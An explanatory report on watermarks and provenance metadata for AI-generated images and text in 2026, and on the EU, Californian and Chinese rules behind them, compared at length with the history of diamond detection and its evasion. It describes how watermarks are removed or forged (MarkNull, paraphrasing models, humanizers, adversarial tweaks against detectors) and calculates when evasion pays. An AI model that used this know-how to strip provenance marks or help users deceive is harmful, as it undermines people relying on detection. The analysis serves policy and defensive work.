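OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to generated images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, which can survive a screenshot, and opened a website where anyone could check an image for both. It extended SynthID to audio on 31 July.

The watermark carries less information than the metadata, so OpenAI uses both where it can. If its checker finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because some images made with OpenAI's tools never had the marks. OpenAI says these include images made through its programming interface (API) with two older models that it plans to retire.

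Bonk (2026) reported on 14 August, in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, that Google had made its visible labels optional but that the invisible SynthID mark would remain. The visible labels probably did little to stop people who meant to deceive. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 put a moving logo on its videos in 2025, but websites soon offered to remove it, and all three that 404 Media tested for *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* worked. Visible labels do, however, let people scrolling past an honest user's picture see that it was made with AI, while a hidden mark helps only if they or the platform check for it.

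### A public detector for four companies' marks

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public after more than a year of limited testing. Kohli (2026) presents it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* as a way to identify content from Google's AI or its partners' tools. A user signs in and uploads an image, video or audio file. For video and audio, the detector also shows which segments carry the watermark.

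Google's detection tool recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, adds that Apple support is coming soon and writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. That claim is too strong, because AI tools also mark pictures that people have only edited with them. A real photograph with a background retouched by AI could test positive.

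Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no accuracy figures in the documents published with the detector. Google's paper on SynthID-Image reports figures for the version it offers to partners. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, that version detected 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging of the edits Google tried, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Those tests predate MarkNull, the 2026 attack that removed the SynthID mark from all 20 pictures its developers tried.

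The public detector could also help people who remove marks, because they can now check whether an attempt has worked. Google limits daily use and bans bulk checking by software, but OpenAI offers software access to its own checker, free up to a usage limit. An attacker could use that access to test altered OpenAI images automatically, though only in small numbers.

Google says more than 180 billion images and videos carry SynthID watermarks, up from just over 100 billion in May (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). If both counts cover the same products, the total grew by about 570 million items a day. Google also says people make about a million verification requests a day, or roughly one for every 570 new items. Most marked content must therefore circulate unchecked, unless platforms check it automatically.

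### Anthropic's text watermark

Text loses its metadata when somebody copies and pastes it, so the mark has to be in the wording. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. The company now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including many released before August.

European law was the reason for the mark, but the mark applies worldwide because Anthropic had no lasting way to limit it by region. The mark contains no information about the user.

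For six of the older models, including Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. If Desyatirikov's test of Haiku 4.5 used changed settings, this might explain why the model's word choices hardly changed after Anthropic said it had begun marking them.

A detected mark means Claude probably processed the text, but it doesn't show who wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that companies could put an AI signature on human-written press releases by using Claude to clean up, translate or format them. According to Anthropic, a translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word, while text that Claude has only proofread may not carry it.

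### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own text watermark, textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, but developers elsewhere can turn the watermark on for text they generate through the API.

Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's paper on textGrain, explained the method in an interview with the Chinese journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In Li's simplified example, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. As with SynthID-Text, the average across all keys is unchanged. The model still chooses randomly with textGrain, whereas in some earlier schemes a fixed key and context completely determined the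 next word, so repeated requests could produce the same wording.

The table gives OpenAI's test results, all at a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Text | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 400 tokens | About 95% |
| Psychology, 200 tokens | About 80% |
| 400 tokens, before any edits | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of the words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% replaced | 17% |
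| Mixed subjects, in Spanish | 69.0% |
| Mixed subjects, in Romanian | 42.2% |

Among the EU's 24 official languages, Spanish had the highest detection rate and Romanian the lowest. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages with rates below 60%, which raised those rates. Detection is also much worse in mathematics.

The drop reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) would also make a larger share of accusations false. Suppose again that a university checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-written and watermarked, and that the detector wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000. If all 1,000 students had replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms, the detector would catch only 170 of their essays. Over a third of its flags would then be false, compared with about one in eleven if the students had edited nothing. A stricter threshold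 would reduce the false alarms but miss even more of the edited essays.

At present, OpenAI gives access to its text detector only to research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, the reliability of detection, or how people understand detection results.

### Tools that claim to remove the marks

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, developers were offering tools to remove its watermark. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), a summary of reporting by Bleeping Computer, describes new websites and a project with more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Almost none of the developers could prove that their tools worked, because Anthropic hadn't released its detector.

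Many removal tools only delete metadata or hidden characters. Deleting metadata removes the C2PA record from a file, but Claude's text watermark has no hidden characters to delete, so a tool would have to rewrite much of the text to remove it. Guillaume Meyer, who made one of the removal tools, admitted that this part didn't work yet.

The failure of these tools is only weak evidence that the watermark is robust. Li and colleagues had already removed SynthID-Text, the scheme that Anthropic adapted, from most passages by asking another language model to rewrite them. A student can do the same with an ordinary chatbot, and restricting the detector doesn't make this any harder. The restriction does prevent the student from confirming that the rewrite worked. It also makes the market for removers less trustworthy, because buyers can't tell a good remover from a useless one.

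### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

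The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. A late amendment postponed it to 2 December for systems already on the market, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to label deepfakes and some published text. For text, Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, explains that the duty covers only material that informs the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper may therefore print AI-written articles without a label if an editor checks them and the newspaper takes legal responsibility, even though the AI company had to watermark the same text.

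On 10 June the European Commission published a code of practice on how to comply with Article 50. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still meet the article's requirements (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Anthropic says the code has about 190 signatories. Information Age lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to it.

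Signatories have to mark most content in at least two ways, because no single technique meets all the requirements. Metadata must carry a digital signature and a timestamp. Ordinary text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). Code snippets are exempt. Watermarks in short texts are hard to detect anyway, but the threshold also lets a person running fake accounts generate short comments and reviews without any mark.

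Signatories must also provide a detector, normally free of charge. Freshfields lists regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups among those who always get free access without volume limits. Anthropic's stated criteria for its text detector cover nearly the same groups. OpenAI's are narrower and don't mention the media or fact-checkers, although OpenAI may give authorities access in some other way.

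A person with a suspicious text may currently have to ask each company separately. The code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could do this through a shared detector, a standard method for passing on queries, or a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the right detector. A signpost would help honest users, but attackers could also use it to learn which watermark to remove.

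### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time as the European rules. It applies to providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. These providers must also offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. Amendments passed in 2025 require large online platforms, from 2027, to look for standard provenance data, show it to users and avoid knowingly removing it, as far as that is technically feasible.

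China's labelling rules have been in force since 1 September 2025. AI services must record a generated file's origin in its metadata and add a visible label if the content could confuse the public. Platforms check uploads and label them as AI-generated if they find metadata, possibly AI-generated if the user declares it, and suspected AI-generated if they find other traces. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels and supplying tools to do so. A remover of the kind that appeared after Anthropic's announcement could be illegal in China even if it worked badly.

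| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026 (2 December for existing systems) | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Machine-readable marks | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Metadata in generated files |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some published text | Provider must offer them | Content that could confuse the public |
| Duties for online platforms | None in Article 50 | From 2027 | Check and label uploads |

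### Open-weight models

All these rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many such models rely on separate software to add the watermark after generation, and a user can delete that step. A developer can instead train the model to produce marked output. This is harder to switch off, but a user can still remove the mark by training the model further.

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other requirements, but not from Article 50. A developer who releases an open image generator in the EU therefore has to provide for marking its output. A person who disables the marking at home for private use has no labelling duty under Article 50, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional activity. Drafts of the code of practice went further, but Freshfields reports that the final version softened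 the requirements for model-level marking.

In California, a company that learns a licensee has disabled its system's marking must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation may work against a business, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. From 2027, sites that host models for download must not knowingly offer systems that don't add the required marks.

The Chinese rules target services offered to the public. They have no special provision for someone who runs an open model privately, but anyone who uploads AI-made content to a platform must declare it, and no one may remove labels.

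Free watermarking software will help developers who want to comply. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has released its text watermark for use with open models and that OpenAI plans to release textGrain too. But reading a mark requires the right key, so each developer who adds a mark also has to run a detector or share the key.

### How much AI content carries a readable mark

No one seems to have published a measurement of the share of AI content in circulation that still carries a readable mark. Google's figure of 180 billion is the number of items marked. Calculating the share would also require the number of unmarked items and the number whose marks have since been damaged.

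A study that mvidmar cites examined 50 widely used AI systems and found that 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking. The study predates the European duty, so the figure may be higher now. The figure is also a share of systems, not of output. If the 19 include the most popular generators, they could account for most AI images, but someone who wanted to deceive could still use one of the other 31.

The share of AI images that come from generators that add marks matters most when a detector finds no mark. Suppose these generators produce 70% of the AI images in circulation, 90% of their marks survive, and a checker can read them all. The checker would recognise 63% of AI images. If half the pictures a newsroom checks are AI-made, and the checker raises no false alarms, a picture with no detectable mark would still have a 27% chance of being AI-made.

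That calculation assumes the pictures sent to the newsroom are typical. People who intend to deceive can choose an unmarked generator or remove the mark, so probably far fewer of their pictures carry a readable mark. If only 10% did, a picture that passed the check would have a 47% chance of being AI-made, barely less than before the check.

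## Where the diamond record applies to AI content and where it does not

In October 2016 GIA announced that its Hong Kong laboratory had found an undisclosed CVD synthetic of just over 5 carats. Rob Bates of JCK thought the news fitted a pattern: "Grower technology improves. Then, detection technology catches up." In his view, detection had not yet caught up, but someone would eventually develop a cheap, easy tester.

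If AI content followed the same pattern, a new watermark remover would be a temporary problem. The diamond record fits Bates's description fairly well, but the length of the lag depends on when one starts counting and who needs the test.

### How long the tests took

| Evasion | Test that answered it | Delay | Who could use the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring with radium, 1904 | Photographic film, known by 1938 | Up to 34 years | Any gemologist |
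| Irradiated and heated yellow stones, on sale by the early 1950s | 595 nm line, 1957 | About 5 years | Gemologists with a spectroscope |
| Heating away the 595 nm line, published in 1978 | H1b and H1c lines, 1986 | 8 years, or over 20 if treaters knew in the 1960s | Laboratories |
| Filling cracks with glass, 1981 or later | Colour flashes, 1987 | 6 years at most | Gemologists with a microscope |
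| Near-colourless HPHT synthetics, on offer in 1996 | DiamondSure and DiamondView, 1996 | None | Major laboratories |
| HPHT whitening, announced in 1999 | 575/637 nm ratio, 2000 | 12 to 15 months | Laboratories with a $250,000 instrument |
| Polishing off "GE POL", 1999 | GIA's records of each stone | Weeks | GIA |
| Synthetic melee, found in 2012 | Automatic screener, 2014 | 2 years | Large dealers and manufacturers |
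| Copied report numbers, 2017 | Match iD viewer, 2022 | None for GIA, 5 years for shops | Shops, for newer diamonds |
| Irradiated green stones, 1904 | None that settles every case | Over 120 years so far | Nobody |

Green stones are the only ones without a general detection method, and the delays in detection have mostly become shorter. But the figure for HPHT whitening understates how long the laboratories took. According to Overton and Shigley, Soviet researchers reported removing colour from light yellow diamonds this way in the late 1960s, and De Beers began working on detection in the 1980s. The treatment still took the trade by surprise in 1999.

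The table also can't include an evasion that nobody has noticed, so it probably makes testers look more successful than they have been.

Laboratories usually caught up long before shops did. GIA (2016) reports that its standard screening and testing identified the Hong Kong stone, so that laboratory had no lag. Bates worried about everyone else, because testers were expensive and screening melee could cost more than the stones were worth. The prediction of a cheap tester has largely come true. Two devices costing $1,099 and $1,299 passed no synthetics as natural in the main ASSURE sample of loose stones. But most of the jewellers Borenstein asked in 2024 still weren't testing.

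Developers of AI classifiers can get samples much faster than gemologists could. They can generate thousands of examples on the day a company releases a new model, whereas GIA had to wait for somebody to send it a stone. But they also have less time to adapt. Ding and colleagues' image collection alone covers 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, more than one a month on average. If retraining took two months, there would nearly always be a couple of generators that a classifier hadn't been trained on.

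### Removing a mark

Buyers paid for the whiteness of General Electric's diamonds, which didn't depend on the letters on the girdle, so a cutter could polish off the letters and keep nearly all of a stone's value. Watermarks have the same weakness because they depend on word choices or pixel values that hardly matter to a reader or viewer.

Removing an inscription can leave evidence. Barrie and Teuthof (2021) found traces of an old report number on the treated diamond that had lost its "BELLATAIRE" inscription.

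Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, looked for similar traces in pictures. They trained a separate detector for each of six published removal methods to tell its output from ordinary pictures. At a target of 1% false alarms, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures. An attacker would want the watermark to be unreadable, the picture to be little changed and the detector not to flag it. Of 750 pictures they checked from five of the methods, only one met all three conditions.

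This helps platforms, but each detector had trained on many examples from the method it was meant to detect, and MarkNull was not one of the six methods. The detectors also seem to respond to the processing rather than the loss of a watermark. One method removed the mark from only 2 of 186 pictures, yet the detector trained on that method caught nearly all of its output. A detector might therefore also flag a photograph that an honest person had cleaned up with similar software.

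An attacker can also adjust pictures to fool a particular detector. When Goonatilake and Ateniese tried this on one method's output, 99.97% of the pictures got past the detector. They then trained a new detector, which separated the adjusted pictures from ordinary ones perfectly. This repeats Bates's pattern with a much shorter lag. The pattern may not continue forever, because they also proved that, under idealised assumptions, a watermark remover could leave no trace. It would have to keep the picture's content and redraw the fine detail exactly as an unmarked picture might have had it.

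### Copying a mark

A forged watermark, like a copied report number, gives an item a false history. In both cases, the examiner can compare the item with the record the mark points to. GIA (2025) did this with the four Dubai forgeries, and Collomosse and Parsons propose it for pictures.

A watermarked text usually has no such record, unless the company logs its output. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) mentions a test by Gloaguen and colleagues that instead uses correlations within a text to recognise a forged watermark.

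The motives for deception differ, though. Diamond forgers want to make a synthetic or treated stone look natural, and hardly anyone gains from the reverse. But a politician caught on video may gain a great deal if the video tests as AI-made. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), calls tricks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real "reversal" attacks.

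Such an attack may not need a forged watermark, because AI tools can mark real photographs that people have only retouched. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show where the edits are, so that viewers can see how little has changed.

### Makers who never agreed to add a mark

General Electric's promise to inscribe its diamonds didn't bind anyone else who owned a press, and treaters in Russia, Sweden and Korea later sold their own stones. Similarly, one AI developer's promise to watermark doesn't bind developers who release models without watermarks, or users who switch off the marking in open models.

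Heat and pressure affect the same defects in a diamond no matter who manufactures or treats it, so the luminescence test developed for General Electric's diamonds also worked on the Russian stones that Smith and colleagues examined. But a watermark detector can't identify output from a model that doesn't add a watermark, so the examiner has to use a classifier instead.

A shortage of brown type IIa diamonds also limited the treaters, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model and generate as much content as they like.

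### Records of stones and of AI outputs

According to JCK's *Diamond Notes*, GIA officials credited the laboratory's computer system, Horizon, with spotting virtually all of the de-inscribed diamonds. They could hardly have known about any it missed. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes closely equivalent internal search tools that could trace videos back to its Sora generator "with high accuracy", but it gives no error rate.

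An AI company can keep a more complete record of its products than GIA can of diamonds, because it can log everything its models produce, while GIA has files only on the stones people send in. But the company's log covers only its own models, and GIA can compare stones from any mine or factory.

GIA could still use its 2013 file to identify the Bellataire diamond in 2021. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, but people may continue sharing its videos for years. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, argues that policymakers should decide who keeps a watermark detector running after a developer drops a model or goes out of business. Policymakers would face the same question about who keeps the developer's logs.

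Logs also raise privacy problems that a file on a diamond doesn't. Even without a log, a company might be able to trace a text to a user by giving each customer a different watermark key and checking which key matches, as *Watermarks Without Verification* explains. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify anyone, but outsiders can't test this.

### What has to survive an evasion

A cutter can change a diamond's shape and polish away its inscription, but the stone has to remain diamond. Nobody can cheaply give a colourless synthetic the clustered nitrogen of a typical natural stone.

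Someone disguising AI-written text can change every word as long as they keep the meaning, and a student may not need to keep even that. Rewording can remove every statistical trace in the original words. Someone faking a picture of a particular politician has less freedom, because the face and the scene have to stay, but they can still redraw the fine detail, which usually holds most of the hidden signal.

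A text can be rewritten only so much before its meaning changes. Repeated paraphrasing can hide a text from a search of logged outputs, but *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* notes that the reason is unclear. The search may be missing texts that still mean the same thing, or the paraphrasing may have changed the meaning too much. In the second case the evasion has partly failed, like recutting a diamond and losing too much of its weight.

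### What a failed attempt costs

A large synthetic diamond takes weeks or months to grow, while MarkNull can process a picture in under a second.

A cheat whose synthetic diamond fails a test can usually still sell it honestly or try another buyer. But the laboratory knows which client submitted the stone and may inform the police. A person who rewrites a text at home doesn't have to show the failed versions to anyone.

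For this reason, knowing whether an attack works once isn't enough. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) measures how success grows with effort, which may be the number of model calls an attacker can make or the number of altered versions they can try. An attempt counts as a success only if the text also keeps its content.

Srinivasan suggests charging for each use of a watermark detector to discourage repeated attempts. Suppose a check costs 10 cents and each rewrite has a two-in-three chance of removing the mark. A student would need one and a half checks per essay on average, which would cost 15 cents. Someone with 100,000 fake reviews would pay about $15,000. A fee could discourage spam, but it would do very little to deter students.

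### One stone and many copies

GIA can cool a diamond in liquid nitrogen, map its surface with a laser and keep it until the examiners are satisfied. A social media platform has to judge enormous numbers of copies, which are often damaged. Platforms routinely recompress uploads, and in Goonatilake and Ateniese's tests, JPEG recompression lowered the detection rate for one removal method to 70%.

Melee dealers also work in bulk, but they can send doubtful stones to a laboratory that can usually determine their origin. There is no comparable laboratory for a doubtful 300-word essay. The text provides little evidence, though an examiner can also ask the writer for drafts or question them about the subject.

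Corrections also work better on diamonds than on AI content. GIA can cross out a false number on the only stone that carries it, but when a platform labels a fake picture, copies elsewhere remain unlabelled.

### Confirming natural origin or AI origin

A pass from DiamondSure is good evidence that a stone is natural. A watermark detector, by contrast, gives useful evidence only when it finds a watermark. Anthropic says its key can't be used to confirm that a person wrote a text or to determine whether another company's model did.

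A camera that signs its photographs is the closer match to a diamond screen. A valid signature would be a reason to accept a picture, and a picture without one would need more investigation.

At present that screen would refer far too many pictures. Suppose 10,000 pictures include 100 that are AI-made, and 5% of the genuine photographs carry a valid signature (the true share is unknown). The screen would pass 495 photographs and refer the other 9,505 pictures. About 1% of those would be AI-made, almost the same proportion as before screening. DiamondSure is useful because it referred only about 5% of natural diamonds.

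The signature is also easier to obtain dishonestly than clustered nitrogen. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence evidence, and that manufacturers need to build secure enclaves (protected areas of hardware) into their devices. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a certificate record how secure the signing device is. A protected key alone would not have prevented the Nikon failure, because the camera's own software accepted the wrong picture for signing. Even a camera without such a flaw could sign a photograph of an AI-generated picture on a screen.

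Writing has no equivalent of a camera that signs its photos. Software could certify that somebody typed an essay, but that person might have copied it from a chatbot.

### When evasion pays

A simple model brings these differences together. Evasion pays if

*p* × *G* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *p* is the chance of passing, *G* is the gain, *C* is the cost of the attempt and *L* is the penalty if caught. The formula assumes the cheat cares only about the average result.

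Suppose a dealer has a one-carat synthetic diamond worth $800, the price De Beers charged in 2020. If we assume the dealer could sell it as a natural diamond for $5,000, hiding its origin would bring in an extra $4,200. We also assume that engraving a copied report number costs $100. The table shows how large the penalty has to be to make cheating unprofitable.

| Buyers | Chance of passing | Penalty needed to deter the dealer |
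|---|---|---|
| One in five tests every stone | 80% | $16,300 |
| Half test every stone | 50% | $4,000 |
| All test, with a 3% false-pass rate | 3% | $27 |

The first two rows assume that a buyer who tests always catches the synthetic. The 3% is about the highest rate consistent with the ASSURE results for the better screeners.

The FTC's maximum penalty was $11,000 per violation in 2004. If a dealer were certain to pay it when caught, it would deter him when half the buyers test, but not when one in five does. The FTC rarely brings such cases, so the expected penalty is much smaller, though its size hardly matters once every buyer tests.

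For the AI case, suppose a student saves ten hours by handing in a model's essay and values each hour at $15, a gain of $150. Suppose also that editing the essay costs $5 and that failing the course would be as bad as losing $2,000. If the university fails only one flagged student in ten, the average penalty for a flag is $200. These dollar amounts are assumptions, but the chances of avoiding a flag come from Karr and colleagues' test of Pangram on research abstracts and OpenAI's tests of textGrain on 400-token texts.

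| What the student hands in | Chance of passing | Average result if a flag costs $2,000 | Average result if a flag costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited text, checked by Pangram | 2.6% | −$1,944 | −$191 |
| Unedited text, checked for textGrain | 8% | −$1,828 | −$172 |
| A quarter of the words replaced, checked for textGrain | 83% | −$221 | +$86 |
| Text from a humanizer, checked by Pangram | 98.5% | +$113 | +$140 |

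Handing in unedited text is not worth the risk, even with the smaller penalty. Replacing a quarter of the words is worthwhile only if the university is lenient. Using the humanizer is worthwhile in both cases, unless the average cost of a flag exceeds about $9,500.

A penalty that large would be hard to defend, because with a 1% false-alarm rate, honest students would lose an average of $95 each. A false alarm in a diamond screen usually means a laboratory fee and some lost time, so buyers lose little by being suspicious.

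The two cases differ most in what the cheat can do to pass the test. The student can raise the chance of passing from about 3% to 98% for an assumed $5. No known treatment at close to that price would get the dealer's ordinary colourless synthetic past a nitrogen screen.

### Reasons for optimism

Optimists can point out that an attacker has to defeat several kinds of evidence at once. A picture may carry signed metadata and a watermark, match an entry in a company's log, and contain traces that a classifier detects. Young and colleagues think linking a watermark to a signed record can provide high-confidence evidence of a picture's history. Diamond laboratories found that a second test often succeeded where the first had failed.

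But extra checks help only if they don't share a weakness. Natural diamonds with a synthetic layer passed three screening tests, and a picture from a generator that adds no marks and keeps no log likewise gets past most of the checks for AI content. The Decoder reports that the Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and only 20 gave high-confidence results. All 20 needed a valid signed record, either in the file or retrieved through a watermark.

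Most people may never try to evade detection. In 1999, GIA found about a dozen diamonds whose inscriptions had been removed. That count is a minimum, but such a low number is consistent with most owners leaving the inscription alone. Srinivasan thinks it is realistic to make evasion difficult for all but the most sophisticated users, so that most AI content remains identifiable. This would help a search engine or a company that wants to keep AI text out of its training data. It would help much less during an election, when one convincing fake might matter more than many labelled pictures.

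Optimists can also point to EU law, which now requires companies to add marks that few would have added everywhere by choice. New York's law against undisclosed diamond coatings did work, but it punished the person who sold the stone, and gemologists could usually prove a violation. The EU requirement applies to AI companies, so a student who rewrites an essay to remove a mark doesn't violate it.

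### Reasons for pessimism

Pessimists expect evaders to defeat any test that relies on wording or fine detail, because retrying is easy. Restricting access to detectors may not help much. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* describes how Diaa and colleagues trained open-weight models to paraphrase watermarked text. The paraphrases evaded every watermark they tested, with negligible loss of quality, and the researchers never had to query a detector. The models also worked on watermarks they hadn't trained against.

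That is strong evidence against relying on a text watermark alone. But an attacker who can't query the detector doesn't know whether a particular rewrite has worked, and a university can keep the essay and test it again. If a developer later trains a classifier on the output of this year's humanizers, it could catch some of the students who used them. Gemologists have often caught treated diamonds that way, years after the treatment. The threat of later detection is much weaker for a fake news picture, which may do its damage within a day.

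Pessimists also doubt that marks will ever cover enough generators. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures do nothing about images from less scrupulous sources. General Electric's inscription had the same limitation, which no agreement among large AI companies can remove.

Classifiers don't need the generator's cooperation, so they can cover part of this gap. A classifier could still catch someone who posts unedited text from an unmarked model, if it recognises that model's style. At present, it can't do much if the person first runs the text through a good humanizer.
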